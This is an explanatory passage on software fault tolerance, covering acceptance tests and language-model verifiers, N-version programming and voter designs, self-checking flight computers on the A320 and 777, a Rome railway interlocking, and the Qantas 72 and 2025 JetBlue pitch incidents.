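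The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a stricter limit cuts *b* from 0.1 to 0.05 but raises *a* from 0.001 to 0.01. Over a million demands on the primary, the stricter limit prevents 50 wrong outputs and adds nearly 9,000 needless interventions. It is worthwhile only if a wrong output does more than about 180 times as much harm as a needless intervention.

Researchers have measured the trade-off between accepting wrong results and rejecting correct ones in language models, using a second model as the acceptance test. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had a small model solve difficult mathematics problems, then had other models judge the solutions without seeing the correct answers. A cheap checking model accepted 42 per cent of the wrong solutions. A stronger one accepted only about 5 per cent of them, but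 it rejected 46 per cent of all solutions although only 39 per cent were wrong. Taken at face value, these figures imply that it rejected roughly one correct solution in seven.

If there is no second alternate, false rejections can outweigh the benefit of a test. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed a language model's attempts to repair faults in real software. The model repaired 32.5 per cent of the faults with one attempt each and no test, but only 25.1 per cent when another model had to approve each repair. This measure counts a missing repair as equal to a wrong one, but in a safety-critical system a missing repair may be much better.

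### Repeated sampling from language models

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. A developer can therefore generate answers one at a time until one passes a test, which machine-learning researchers call a verifier. This has the structure of a recovery block, except that every alternate is the same program, and its answers vary by chance rather than through separate design.

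In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave models short programming tasks and used the tasks' original tests as the verifier. They then checked whether the accepted programs were correct with a much larger set of hidden tests. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model, however many times they tried, because too many of their accepted programs were wrong.

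The limit follows from the same quantities as before. Iyengar derived an exact formula for the chance of delivering a correct answer after a given number of attempts. Suppose a task is hard enough that the model is wrong 90 per cent of the time, and the verifier accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers and every correct one. If the attempts are independent, the formula gives these results:

| Attempts allowed | Correct answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
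|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 5 | 34% | 31% | 35% |
| 20 | 52% | 47% | 1% |

Additional attempts mostly produce answers where there would have been none, and nearly half of those answers are wrong. In a vehicle, this would replace detected losses of output with hazardous failures. Stroebl and colleagues calculated the best number of attempts if a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good. It was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even with no penalty for computing time. The models solved the easy tasks quickly, so later attempts went mainly to hard tasks, on which a program that passed the tests was more likely to be wrong.

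The original tests in that study never rejected a correct program. Stroebl and colleagues considered false rejections a smaller problem, since the model can try again, and thought it unclear whether a verifier would reject every correct solution in practice. *VerifierBench* (2026) provides evidence that this happens when language models write the verifiers. Between 88 and 96 per cent of false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every test case for their task, whether correct or not. In one batch of 222 verifiers, about a third did this, which means that neither another attempt nor a better alternate could pass them.

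Later work also examined how *b* changes as the program under test improves. Zhou and colleagues used 15 models both to solve problems and to check solutions, and found that strong models' errors were harder to detect than weak models' errors. Using the same checking model throughout, Rajput and colleagues measured a false-accept rate of 12 per cent for the smallest model they tested and 55 per cent for one 28 times as large, though the rates for their three largest models were too close to distinguish. Iyengar reports that the false-accept rate of the original tests for one set of programming tasks rose from 1.5 per cent for a weak model to 31 per cent for GPT-4o.

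This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models are less trustworthy, because the two results concern different proportions. Iyengar measured how often wrong programs pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the error rate among programs that had passed. Suppose a weak model is wrong 90 per cent of the time and 2 per cent of its errors pass, while a strong model is wrong 10 per cent of the time and 30 per cent of its errors pass. About 15 per cent of the weak model's accepted answers are then wrong, compared with 3 per cent for the strong one. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same advantage for stronger models from Bayes' theorem, assuming that *b* stays constant.

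In a recovery block, a better primary may improve safety less than its error rate *p* suggests if the acceptance test passes a larger share *b* of its errors. If an improvement reduces *p* from 0.01 to 0.001 but raises *b* from 0.1 to 0.5, the rate of undetected errors, *pb*, falls by half, not by nine-tenths. Developers would therefore have to measure *b* again after each new release. Some can also adjust the test's threshold, though a test that only passes or fails a program has none. Iyengar found that most of 19 scoring models passed a stronger model's errors more often at a fixed threshold, but the pattern disappeared once he set the threshold separately for each model.

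Adding more tests helps only if they miss different errors. Iyengar used eight language models as judges and found that at least six of them accepted a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems. Replacing a single judgement with a majority vote over nine changed the final success rate on these problems by at most 0.3 percentage points, but raised it by up to 4.8 points on graduate-level science questions. A model may also be a poor judge of its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that, on questions about medical images, models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even when they weren't told which model had produced them.

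Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculated how many wrong answers remain after several checks that tend to miss the same errors. In his example, half the answers are initially wrong, each check misses 30 per cent of errors, and the correlation between checks is 0.3. If the checks were independent, only 0.24 per cent of the answers that pass five of them would be wrong. With the correlation, 4.7 per cent are wrong, about 20 times as many. Han recommends using a different kind of model or a different source of evidence instead of adding more of the same checks. He tested his theory only on artificial data, but his advice agrees with the measurements.

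Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024, and their error rates are far higher than any vehicle could tolerate, so the individual percentages are of little use for predicting how a flight computer or a robot's turning routine would perform. The limit set by *pb* and the danger of shared mistakes still apply to these systems because they follow from the structure of the scheme.

An acceptance test's own record can understate how many errors it lets through. In another experiment, Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained a model on corrections of the answers that the verifier had rejected. By the verifier's measure, the share of delivered answers that were wrong stayed at about 3 per cent, while the true figure ranged from 14 to 32 per cent. This was a single training run, but the cause is general, and a robot's log of rejected commands likewise omits the errors that its test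 accepted. To estimate *b*, developers need another way to identify wrong outputs. Han adds that they should measure it on the program's own errors, since a test that catches artificial mistakes may still miss the ones the program tends to make.

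## N-version programming and the design of voters

N-version programming replaces the acceptance test with a voter, so developers don't have to specify in advance how to recognise a wrong answer. The same voter can also serve many applications, whereas each needs its own acceptance test. The approach works only if the versions rarely make the same mistake and the voter can detect when the outputs of correct versions agree.

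### Writing the versions

Avižienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes the process his group at the University of California, Los Angeles, had developed since 1975. It starts with a common specification, which must state completely what the versions do but should leave out how, because every suggested method makes the versions more alike. The specification also defines cross-check points, where all versions submit certain results for comparison, and recovery points, where a failed version can receive a corrected state. For each point it gives the decision algorithm, the permitted difference between outputs, and the system's response to every possible result, including a failure to agree.

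Each version outputs its results in a comparison vector, a list of values in a fixed order and format. For the warehouse robot, it might contain the turn and the running total of the robot's rotation. Frequent cross-check points expose errors sooner, but they require every version to calculate the same intermediate values, which leaves the teams less freedom.

Each version has its own programming team, and the teams are not allowed to communicate directly. Avižienis wanted to close every "fault leak", meaning any route by which one mistake can reach two versions. These routes include casual conversations, a misleading manual and a compiler that all the teams use. A coordinating team writes the final specification and test data, reviews the work and tests each version. It also answers questions, only in writing, and decides whether each answer goes to one team or to all. If a team asks whether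 the angles on the warehouse map run clockwise, the specification is probably unclear, and everyone should get the answer. If no team asks, they may all make the same wrong assumption. The coordinating team keeps the messages so that researchers can search them for a leak if two versions turn out to have similar faults.

The specification may also require the teams to differ in training, algorithms, tools or programming language. In one of the UCLA studies, six teams wrote an automatic landing program for an airliner in six languages. In another study, programmers wrote 18 versions of an airport scheduler from three specifications, one in a formal language, one in structured notation and one in English. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), AI coding agents write the versions instead of people.

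N-version programming doesn't suit every program. Avižienis thought that a very detailed or obviously simple specification leaves too little room for different solutions, and that thorough testing or a proof of a single version may then be better. The teams also have to stay isolated after delivery. When two versions turn out to share a fault, separate teams have to repair them without consulting each other, or the repair may introduce a new common mistake.

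### Running the versions together

A supervising program, the executive, runs the versions in parallel. In each cycle of the robot's control program, it would do the following:

1. Give every version the same inputs.
2. Let the versions run to the next cross-check point.
3. Collect their comparison vectors, and treat any version that misses the time limit as failed.
4. Apply the decision algorithm to the vectors.
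5. Deliver the agreed output and let the versions continue.

The first step takes some care. If three computers read the compass a few milliseconds apart while the robot is turning, they will calculate different turns even if all the programs are correct. The third step makes the system as slow as its slowest version. UCLA's executive, DEDIX, ran as software on a local network, which delayed the exchange of results, so Avižienis recommended special hardware for real-time use.

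The executive can contain design faults too. Several teams could each write one, but Avižienis thought it might be more practical to verify a single executive, since it has limited functions and works with any set of versions.

Outvoting a wrong output does not repair the version that produced it. Suppose one version has added −358 to its running total, which is now −268, while the other two have the correct total of 92. The faulty version will keep producing wrong results whenever it uses the total, and a failure in one of the others would then leave no majority. At the next recovery point, all three report their totals in the format the specification prescribes. The decision algorithm finds the consensus value of 92, and the faulty version loads it and continues. A version that stores its data in a different form has to convert the values first.

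Avižienis calls this community error recovery, a form of forward recovery that depends on the majority being right. If two versions had a total of −268, the same procedure would overwrite the correct 92 and leave all three versions wrong.

Even fault-free versions may need this correction. In *Study of Fault Tolerant Software Technology for Dynamic Systems*, a report for NASA, Caglayan and Zacharias (1985) warn that versions whose outputs the system does not select can drift away from the others, especially in programs that combine floating-point arithmetic with feedback. Suppose each version calculates its steering command partly from a running sum of past errors, and rounding makes one sum grow by 0.01 degrees more per command than the others. At 20 commands a second, the difference reaches half a degree after 2.5 seconds and 12 degrees after a minute. The robot follows the selected command,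 so its movements do not correct the unselected version's sum.

### The probability that two out of three fail

Suppose that each of three versions fails on a given demand with probability *q*, independently of the others. The vote loses its correct majority if exactly two versions fail or if all three do. There are three possible pairs, and the probability that a particular pair fails while the third version works is *q*²(1 − *q*). All three fail with probability *q*³. The total has the same form as for three computers that break down independently:

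3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³ = 3*q*² − 2*q*³.

If *q* is 0.001, the result is 0.000002998, or about three failures per million demands. A single version would fail 1,000 times per million, so the vote reduces the failure rate by a factor of about 334. The vote helps only if *q* is below one half, because above that the majority is wrong more often than a single version.

These three failures per million are hazardous only when the two failed versions give the same wrong output, which then wins the majority vote. If their outputs differ, the voter finds no agreement and can report an error. Vouk and McAllister (1990), in *Multi-Version Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance*, relate the chance of a match to the number of possible outputs. When the answer is yes or no, any two wrong answers match, so all three failures per million are hazardous. If there are 100 equally likely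 wrong answers, two failed versions match by chance once in 100 times, and the hazardous rate falls to about three per 100 million.

A shared fault removes this advantage, because if the same mistake makes two versions give the same wrong answer, the number of other possible wrong answers does not matter. If one pair of versions failed together in this way on only one demand in 100,000, those failures alone would be more than three times as many as the formula predicts. In experiments, separately written programs have not failed independently.

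The formula also assumes that the versions are equally good. If one version fails with probability 0.001 and the other two with probability 0.1, the two weaker ones fail together on about one demand in 100. They then form the majority, so the vote fails about ten times as often as the best version would alone. Vouk and McAllister found the same effect in simulations when the versions differed too much in reliability.

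### Five voters

The table shows what five kinds of voter do when the robot should turn 30 degrees. Two of them treat outputs that differ by no more than 0.5 degrees as equal, and return the first output in the group they choose.

| Voter | 30.0, 30.1, 80.0 | 30.0, 80.0, 80.0 | 30.0, 30.1, 12.0, 47.0, 80.0 | 30.0, 30.1, 47.0, 80.0, 80.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact majority | No output | 80.0 | No output | No output |
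| Majority within 0.5 | 30.0 | 80.0 | No output | No output |
| Median | 30.1 | 80.0 | 30.1 | 47.0 |
| Plurality within 0.5 | 30.0 | 80.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 or 80.0, at random |
| Average with equal weights | 46.7 | 63.3 | 39.8 | 53.4 |

Exact majority voting suits outputs such as "stop" or a count of parcels. With calculated numbers, a harmless difference in the last digit, such as 30.0 versus 30.1, can prevent a majority. The voter delivers a wrong answer only if more than half the versions produce exactly that answer.

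A tolerance solves the rounding problem, but if it is too narrow, the voter rejects correct outputs. If it is too wide, a wrong output can join the majority, and the voter may then deliver it. With outputs of 30.0, 30.4 and 30.8 and a tolerance of 0.5, the middle output matches both others, but they do not match each other, so the designer also has to decide whether the three form a group.

The median is the middle value, and it needs no tolerance. As long as more than half the versions are correct, it lies between two correct outputs or equals one. It may still be right when most versions have failed, provided their errors fall on both sides, as with 12, 47 and 80 when 47 is correct. If the errors all fall on the same side, the median can be a wrong value that only one version produced, such as the 47.0 in the last column. A median voter also doesn't detect disagreement between versions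 unless the designer adds a separate check. Torres-Pomales describes a generalised form that works for positions as well as single numbers. It repeatedly removes the two outputs that are furthest apart until one is left.

A plurality voter chooses the largest group of matching outputs, even if it is not a majority. Vouk and McAllister's version, consensus voting, breaks ties at random. It works well when wrong outputs differ from one another, because two correct versions can then outvote three failed ones. When wrong outputs match, it may deliver one that a majority voter would have withheld. In trials with 20 programs, many of which failed on the same inputs, they confirmed that consensus voting was at least as reliable as majority voting. They recommend it if a wrong answer does as much harm as no answer. For a robot that can stop safely, a wrong answer is worse than none, and a random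 choice between 30 and 80 degrees would be hard to justify.

A weighted average combines all the outputs, so a single extreme value can spoil the result. Weights based on, for example, each version's past record or its distance from the other outputs can reduce this influence. Suppose each output's weight is the inverse square of its distance to the nearest other output. For 30.0, 30.1 and 80.0, the wrong output has about 1/250,000 the weight of either of the others, and the average is 30.05. But this rule gives more weight to outputs that are close together, so if two versions gave 80.0 and 80.1, the correct 30.0 would have almost no weight.

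Torres-Pomales describes predictive voters, which extrapolate an expected value from previous results and choose the output closest to it. This favours smooth movement, but it could reject a correct command to swerve suddenly. He also describes a two-stage design in which acceptance tests remove obviously bad outputs before the vote. For the warehouse robot, these tests would discard a turn of −358 degrees even if two versions had calculated it.

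### When correct versions round differently

In the table, the correct outputs differ by only a tenth of a degree. Correct versions can also produce completely different outputs, because a program may take another path when a number crosses a threshold. Suppose the specification tells the robot to start steering round a crate once it is less than 5 metres away. It should then pass on the left if the gap there is at least 1.2 metres wide, and on the right otherwise. Three versions calculate the distance and the gap from the same sensor data, with slightly different rounding:

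| Version | Distance to crate (metres) | Gap on the left (metres) | Turn (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0001 | Not needed yet | 0 |
| B | 4.9999 | 1.2001 | −20 (left) |
| C | 4.9998 | 1.1999 | 20 (right) |

All three versions followed the specification, and any of their commands would be safe for the moment, but no two commands match. B and C would still have agreed if there were only the first threshold, but the second separates them as well.

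Susan Brilliant, John Knight and Nancy Leveson identified this difficulty and named it the consistent comparison problem. *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues*, a chapter of a textbook on software fault tolerance, sets out their analysis. Versions without faults can fail to reach a consensus, even though any of them would have worked alone. The problem has occurred in several experiments with N-version programming. Its frequency depends on the application and the programs, so there is no general way to estimate it.

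At 1 metre per second and 20 commands per second, the robot covers 5 centimetres between commands. If two versions' distances differ by 1 millimetre, the 5-metre threshold will fall between them on about one approach in 50.

A tolerance in the voter does not solve the problem, because one wide enough to accept −20 and 20 as the same turn would be useless for detecting errors. Adding a tolerance to the comparison, so that anything below 5.001 metres counts as less than 5, only moves the threshold, and two versions can still calculate 5.0009 and 5.0011, on either side of it. Rounding to the nearest centimetre fails in the same way, because 4.9949 becomes 4.99 while 4.9951 becomes 5.00.

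Brilliant, Knight and Leveson proved that no other rounding rule would work if the versions cannot communicate. With whole numbers, for example, a successful rule would have to give the same result for any two numbers that differ by one. It would then give the same result for 1 and 2, for 2 and 3, and so on along the whole scale. Every distance would become the same number, and the robot could not use it to judge how near the crate is.

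The versions could instead exchange their distances before each comparison and continue with an agreed value. According to the textbook chapter, this is impractical because the versions would have to wait for each other at every such comparison, and the specification would have to prescribe the calculations that lead up to it.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson proposed a confidence signal instead. Each version sends the signal when a value is so close to a threshold that another version might take a different path, and the voter ignores that version's output for that cycle. In the example, all three versions would send the signal, so the robot would have to skip a command or stop.

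How well this works depends on what the versions remember:

- If they calculate each output only from current inputs, the disagreement usually disappears as soon as the inputs change.
- If they store a decision but keep reviewing it, they will agree again after some time. An aircraft's flight mode may depend on its height above the ground, for example, and versions that entered different modes will correct this as the height changes. Until then, a version without confidence has to stay out of the vote, which reduces the system's fault tolerance.
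- If they store a decision permanently, they may never agree again. One version might conclude that a sensor has failed and ignore it from then on, while another continues to use it. The only practical response is to switch to a backup or a fail-safe system.

### When several answers are right

Versions can also disagree because the specification permits more than one answer. In the textbook chapter's example, two correct programs may find different solutions to the same equation. Similarly, if the specification only requires the robot to avoid the crate ahead, one version may turn 20 degrees left and another 20 degrees right. Both turns are correct, but a voter that averaged them would send the robot straight into the crate.

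If a third version fails and outputs a turn of 3 degrees, a median voter selects that wrong command because it lies between the two correct ones, −20 and 20. A majority voter would output nothing, which is safe if the robot then stops, but it treats the difference between two good routes as an error.

Voting on each command separately is also risky. In one cycle, two of three versions might steer left, and in the next, after a small change in position, two might steer right. Either command would be safe if the robot kept to it, but alternating between them takes the robot towards the crate.

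One remedy is to restore a single right answer, for instance with a rule that the robot passes on the left whenever both sides are free. However, this makes the versions more alike and adds another threshold, since each version must decide whether a side is free. A second remedy is to vote on the side first and then have all versions plan a route on that side. They could still choose different distances from the crate, so the voter would need a wide tolerance. A third is to check each route on its own, as the designers of the rover with two planners did.

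### Voting first and testing afterwards

The consensus recovery block combines a voter with an acceptance test. Torres-Pomales attributes it to Scott and describes two layers of decision, which work as follows:

1. Run all the versions on the same input.
2. Compare their outputs and deliver the agreed one, if there is one.
3. If there is no agreement, apply an acceptance test to the outputs one at a time.
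4. Deliver the first output that passes.
5. If none passes, report a failure.

When the versions propose turns of −20, 3 and 20 degrees, no two agree, so the vote fails. The acceptance test then checks each proposed path against the map. It accepts the first command, which avoids the crate, and the robot goes left. The scheme can therefore handle several right answers, as long as the wrong ones do not match each other.

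Voting before testing does not protect against a wrong consensus. If two versions output a turn of 80 degrees when 30 is correct, the system delivers 80 without running the test. A designer who considers such shared mistakes the main danger could put the test before the vote, as in the two-stage design.

The second layer mainly provides continuity of output. Three independent versions might each fail once in 1,000 demands. If there is only one right answer and wrong outputs never match, a majority voter would never deliver a wrong output, but it would deliver nothing about three times per million demands. In nearly all of these cases, one output is correct and two are wrong. An acceptance test that misses 10 per cent of errors and never rejects a correct output could then check the three in random order until one passes. It would deliver the correct output about 90 per cent of the time and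 a wrong one about 10 per cent.

The hybrid therefore recovers about 2.7 of the three lost outputs per million, but it also produces 0.3 hazardous ones. This would be a good trade-off for an aircraft that must keep flying, but not for a warehouse robot that can stop. Torres-Pomales notes that reliability models predict higher reliability for the combination than for either method alone, but warns that its added complexity could make the real system less reliable.

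### Selecting an output from fewer comparisons

Xu describes a scheme called t/(n−1)-variant programming, which borrows a method for finding faulty units in a computer system. The number of variants is *n*, and *t* is the largest number that may be wrong at once. The method narrows the possibly faulty variants down to at most *n* − 1, which leaves at least one that must be correct. The system can therefore identify a correct variant without having to find every faulty one.

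With five variants, of which up to two may fail, the scheme works like this:

1. Run all five variants in parallel.
2. Compare the first output with the second, the second with the third, and the third with the fourth.
3. Use the three results to look up which variant must be correct.
4. Deliver that variant's output.

| First and second | Second and third | Third and fourth | Variant to deliver |
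|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same or different | First |
| Same | Different | Different | First |
| Different | Same | Same | Fourth |
| Different | Different | Same | Fourth |
| Same | Different | Same | Fifth |
| Different | Same | Different | Fifth |
| Different | Different | Different | Fifth |

Suppose the first two outputs match, the third differs from the second, and the fourth differs from the third. If the first two were wrong, the third and fourth would both have to be right, because no more than two variants can fail, and they would match. Since they differ, the first two must be correct.

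If the outputs instead form two matching pairs, one pair must be wrong. That accounts for both permitted failures, so the fifth variant is correct even though the system has not compared its output with anything. This argument assumes that all correct variants match, so rounding differences and problems with several right answers cause the same difficulties as they do for other voters.

The scheme needs only three comparisons, whereas comparing every pair of five outputs would take ten. Xu argues that this makes the adjudicator simpler and therefore more trustworthy. The fifth variant can also provide a reduced service, since its output does not have to match the others. However, a majority voter with five versions can also tolerate two failures, so the scheme is guaranteed to survive no more failures than majority voting.

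Xu adds that it can sometimes deliver a correct result even when most variants are wrong. Suppose the five outputs are 30.0, 30.1, 12.0, 47.0 and 80.0, and the correct turn is 30. The first two match and the next two comparisons fail, so the system delivers 30.0, while a majority voter would deliver nothing. But if the same numbers arrive in the order 12.0, 30.0, 47.0, 30.1 and 80.0, all three comparisons fail and the system delivers 80.0.

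There are ten ways to place two correct outputs among five. If the three wrong outputs all differ, the system delivers a correct output in six of these arrangements and a wrong one in the other four. Torres-Pomales reports that the scheme has a lower probability of failure than N-version programming with a simple voter. However, the simple voter would be safer here for a robot that can stop, because it would deliver no output in any of the ten arrangements.

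## N-self-checking software and its use in aircraft and railways

In N-self-checking software, each component checks its own output and withholds it if it may be wrong, and a spare then takes over. This is easier than voting, which requires finding the right answer among several outputs. The method suits machines that send a steady stream of commands to motors or hydraulic actuators, because these can usually go without a new command for a fraction of a second, whereas a wrong command can do harm at once.

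### Two forms of self-checking component

The form with an acceptance test needs only one variant, such as the warehouse robot's subtraction routine. It costs little to build, but a wrong output that passes the test reaches the motors without any further check.

The other form uses two variants and a comparator. If the subtraction routine calculates −358 degrees and the arrow routine calculates 2 degrees, the comparator blocks both results, including the correct one.

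According to Powell and colleagues, only one of the two variants has to provide the full function. The other can calculate the same result less accurately, work back from the result to the input, or check intermediate results. These simpler variants save work but weaken the check. If the second routine rounds every turn to the nearest 5 degrees, the comparator has to allow a difference of 2.5 degrees and can miss errors of that size. If the second routine works backwards, it will accept the turn of −358 degrees, as the reversal check did.

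In *Fault-Tolerant Avionics*, Hitt and Mulcare (2001) cite a definition of safety as the probability that an output is either correct or detectably wrong. This definition fits self-checking components, because one that disconnects itself counts as safe. In an aircraft, however, disconnecting is of little use unless something else takes over.

### How a hot spare takes over

A hot spare is a second self-checking component that runs all the time without controlling anything. The handover works like this:

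1. Both components receive the same inputs and calculate an output in every cycle.
2. The active component drives the actuators and regularly sends the spare a message to show that it is working.
3. If its check fails, the active component disconnects its output and stops sending messages.
4. When the messages stop arriving, the spare connects its own output.

If the messages come every 20 milliseconds and the spare waits until two are missing, the actuators receive no new command for 20 to 40 milliseconds. The spare has been processing the inputs all along, so the system, unlike a recovery block, does not restore an earlier state or start another program.

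Ariane 5 also had a hot spare, but both units ran the same program, and the active unit kept transmitting after it had failed. A self-checking component therefore needs a way to cut its output that works even when its program has failed, and the spare needs some protection against the design fault that stopped the first component.

### What a second pair adds

Suppose each component is a pair of lanes, where a lane is a variant with its own processor. Each lane produces a wrong output with a probability of 0.0001 per hour, and both lanes of a pair produce the same wrong output with a probability of 0.0000001 per hour.

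Either lane can cause a mismatch, so the pair disconnects with a probability of about 0.0002 per hour, twice the probability that a single lane fails. The pair delivers a wrong output only when both lanes produce the same wrong output, which happens 1,000 times less often than a wrong output from a single lane.

A second pair that fails independently of the first makes a loss of service much rarer, because service is lost only if both pairs disconnect in the same hour. The probability of this is 0.0002², or 0.00000004.

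| Arrangement | Loss of service per hour | Undetected wrong output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One lane, no check | None | 0.0001 |
| One pair | 0.0002 | 0.0000001 |
| Two pairs | 0.00000004 | 0.0000001 |
| Three pairs | 0.000000000008 | 0.0000001 |

The last column does not change after the first pair because, when both active lanes agree on a wrong output, the comparator finds no mismatch and the spare never takes over. With two pairs, an undetected wrong output is two and a half times as likely as a loss of service, so a third pair would reduce only the less likely failure. To make the output safer, developers have to improve the check or make the two lanes less likely to share a mistake. Powell and colleagues likewise name ineffective checking as the main cause of failure in self-checking components.

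The figures for loss of service are also sensitive to shared design faults. If both pairs run the same two programs, a design fault in one program can disconnect both pairs on the same input. If 1 per cent of disconnections had this cause, the system would lose service with a probability of about 0.000002 per hour, 50 times the figure in the table.

### The Airbus A320

The Airbus A320 is a fly-by-wire airliner, meaning computers translate the pilots' stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. The computers raise or lower the nose by moving the elevators, hinged flaps on the tail.

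Each flight control computer is a self-checking pair. Its control lane and monitor lane have separate processors, memories and power supplies, and they run differently designed programs. Both lanes calculate the commands from the same inputs, and each compares its results with the other's. Only the control lane drives the elevators, and a mismatch isolates its output.

Four of these computers can control pitch. Two are Elevator and Aileron Computers (ELACs) and two are Spoiler and Elevator Computers (SECs). The two types come from different manufacturers and use different processors. Each type has its own pair of programs, so there are four pitch control programs.

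One computer controls the elevators at a time, and the others stand by in a fixed order. According to Airbus' operating manual for A320 crews, the order is ELAC 2, ELAC 1, then one of the SECs. Powell and colleagues report that a new computer can take over without noticeably jerking the control surface.

The table shows what this design should do about four kinds of fault.

| Fault | Expected result |
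|---|---|
| A processor in ELAC 2 breaks | ELAC 2 disconnects and ELAC 1 takes over |
| One ELAC program contains a design fault | Both ELACs may disconnect, and a SEC takes over |
| Both ELAC programs contain the same mistake | The lanes agree, and a wrong command reaches the elevators |
| The requirements for all four programs contain a mistake | Any of the computers may send a wrong command |

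According to Laprie, a system of comparator pairs needs four variants to tolerate one design fault, and the A320 has four. It can tolerate more hardware failures than design faults, since any one of four computers can control pitch. Hitt and Mulcare write that fly-by-wire controls typically have to keep working after two failures, while an automatic landing system, which the aircraft needs only briefly, has to keep working after only one.

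The control surfaces partly duplicate each other, so the aircraft can survive losing all computer control of some of them, provided the computers fail safely. If every computer fails, the pilots have a limited manual backup. For pitch, this is a mechanical link to the horizontal stabiliser, the larger surface to which the elevators are attached.

### The Boeing 777

Boeing used different microprocessors and compilers in the 777's primary flight computers but common source code, as Y. C. Yeh of Boeing describes in *Triple-Triple Redundant 777 Primary Flight Computer* (1996). The aircraft has three of these computers, all of the same type, and each has three lanes. Each lane in a computer has a different microprocessor and runs a program built with a different compiler, the tool that translates source code into machine instructions.

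In each computer, one lane issues commands while the other two monitor it or stand by. The three computers also exchange their proposed commands, and each selects the median. A wrong command from one computer therefore takes effect only if both the monitoring lanes and the comparison with the other computers fail to catch it.

This design protects against mistakes in a chip or a compiler. Hitt and Mulcare mention one such mistake, a design error in the floating-point unit of a widely used microprocessor. But a mistake in the source code would be present in all nine lanes. The A320's separately designed programs offer some protection against that, though neither design can rely on its diversity to catch a mistake in the requirements. In case all three computers fail, Boeing provided a direct mode in which the pilots' commands reach the actuators through simpler electronics.

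### The interlocking at Rome Termini

A railway interlocking controls signals and switches so that two trains never receive conflicting routes. Powell and colleagues describe a computer-based interlocking that Ansaldo Segnalamento Ferroviario, an Italian signalling company, built for Termini station in Rome. Self-checking pairs of computers beside the track operate the signals and switches and report where the trains are. The central unit that sends them orders has three computers, called sections, which vote.

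Separate teams wrote the application programs for the three sections in different languages. The sections also encode their data differently and store programs and data at different memory addresses. Each section has its own power supply and regularly tests itself.

The sections vote in software. Each also reports to a hardware device, the exclusion logic, whether it agrees with each of the other two. The device powers a section's transmitter only while that section and at least one other both report that they agree with each other. Suppose section 3 wrongly treats an occupied track as free. Sections 1 and 2 agree with each other but not with section 3, so the device cuts the power to section 3's transmitter, and section 3 can no longer send orders to signals.

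Excluding section 3 is most useful when another section fails later. If section 3 had stayed in the vote and section 2 then made the same error, the two would outvote section 1 and could send a train onto the occupied track. With section 3 excluded, sections 1 and 2 form a self-checking pair, so when they disagree, the system sends no order and the trains wait. In the meantime, technicians can repair section 3 and put it back into service.

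The system can continue after one failure and stop safely after a second. But if two sections make the same mistake at the same time, the device excludes the correct section.

### Qantas flight 72

Airbus also uses self-checking flight control computers on the larger A330. On 7 October 2008, an A330 operating Qantas flight 72 from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet when its computers twice pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) published its final report in 2011.

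The aircraft had three air data inertial reference units, which measure values such as speed, attitude and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). One unit had begun to send short bursts of wrong data, or spikes. Some gave an angle of attack of about 50 degrees when the real angle was about 2. A wing stalls at such a steep angle, so the computers lowered the nose.

Airbus had designed the computers to handle spikes. They normally used the average of the angles from units 1 and 2, and compared both with the median of all three units. If one differed too much, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted longer than a second, they rejected the unit for the rest of the flight. However, the computers went back to current values after the 1.2 seconds, so if the first spike had ended within a second and another was present at that moment,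 they accepted the second spike as real.

The ATSB classed this limitation of the algorithm as a significant safety issue. The programs had followed their specification, but the specification prescribed a flawed algorithm, so a second team working from it would have reproduced the gap. A computer that used the median of the three values as its input would have ignored any spike from a single unit. For example, the median of 2, 2 and 50 is 2.

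The combination of spikes was very rare. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours of the A330 and the related A340 in which the limitation had led to a nose-down command. Testing would probably not have found the limitation unless somebody had thought of two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The investigators could not determine what triggered the faulty unit's behaviour. Airbus later changed the algorithm.

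### The A320 event of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped without a command from the crew and the aircraft lost about 100 feet. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from the preliminary findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), as reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website.

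France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, took part in the inquiry. Its notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, states that the nose-down movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and probably occurred during a switch between ELACs. In an entry quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*, JetBlue told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that flight data pointed to ELAC 2, for which there had been a pitch fault message.

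Aviation Week's *EASA orders immediate Airbus A320 flight control software changes* reports that the aircraft had the newest ELAC software. Airbus had introduced this release, L104, to support its programme to make its aircraft safer than the rules require, which is described in Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026).

Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), an alert sent to airlines on 28 November, identified a vulnerability to solar flares in one model of the computer, the ELAC B, when it runs L104 software. In the worst case, the elevators could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier ELAC B software did not have the problem, and neither did any software for another model, the ELAC E.

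Software affects what happens after radiation causes a physical fault. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that a single high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory or processor. The landing gear software he helped to write for the Airbus A380 kept three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit inverted. If a particle corrupted one copy, the program could detect this and restore the value from another. A new software release can therefore make a computer more or less vulnerable to radiation even when the hardware stays the same.

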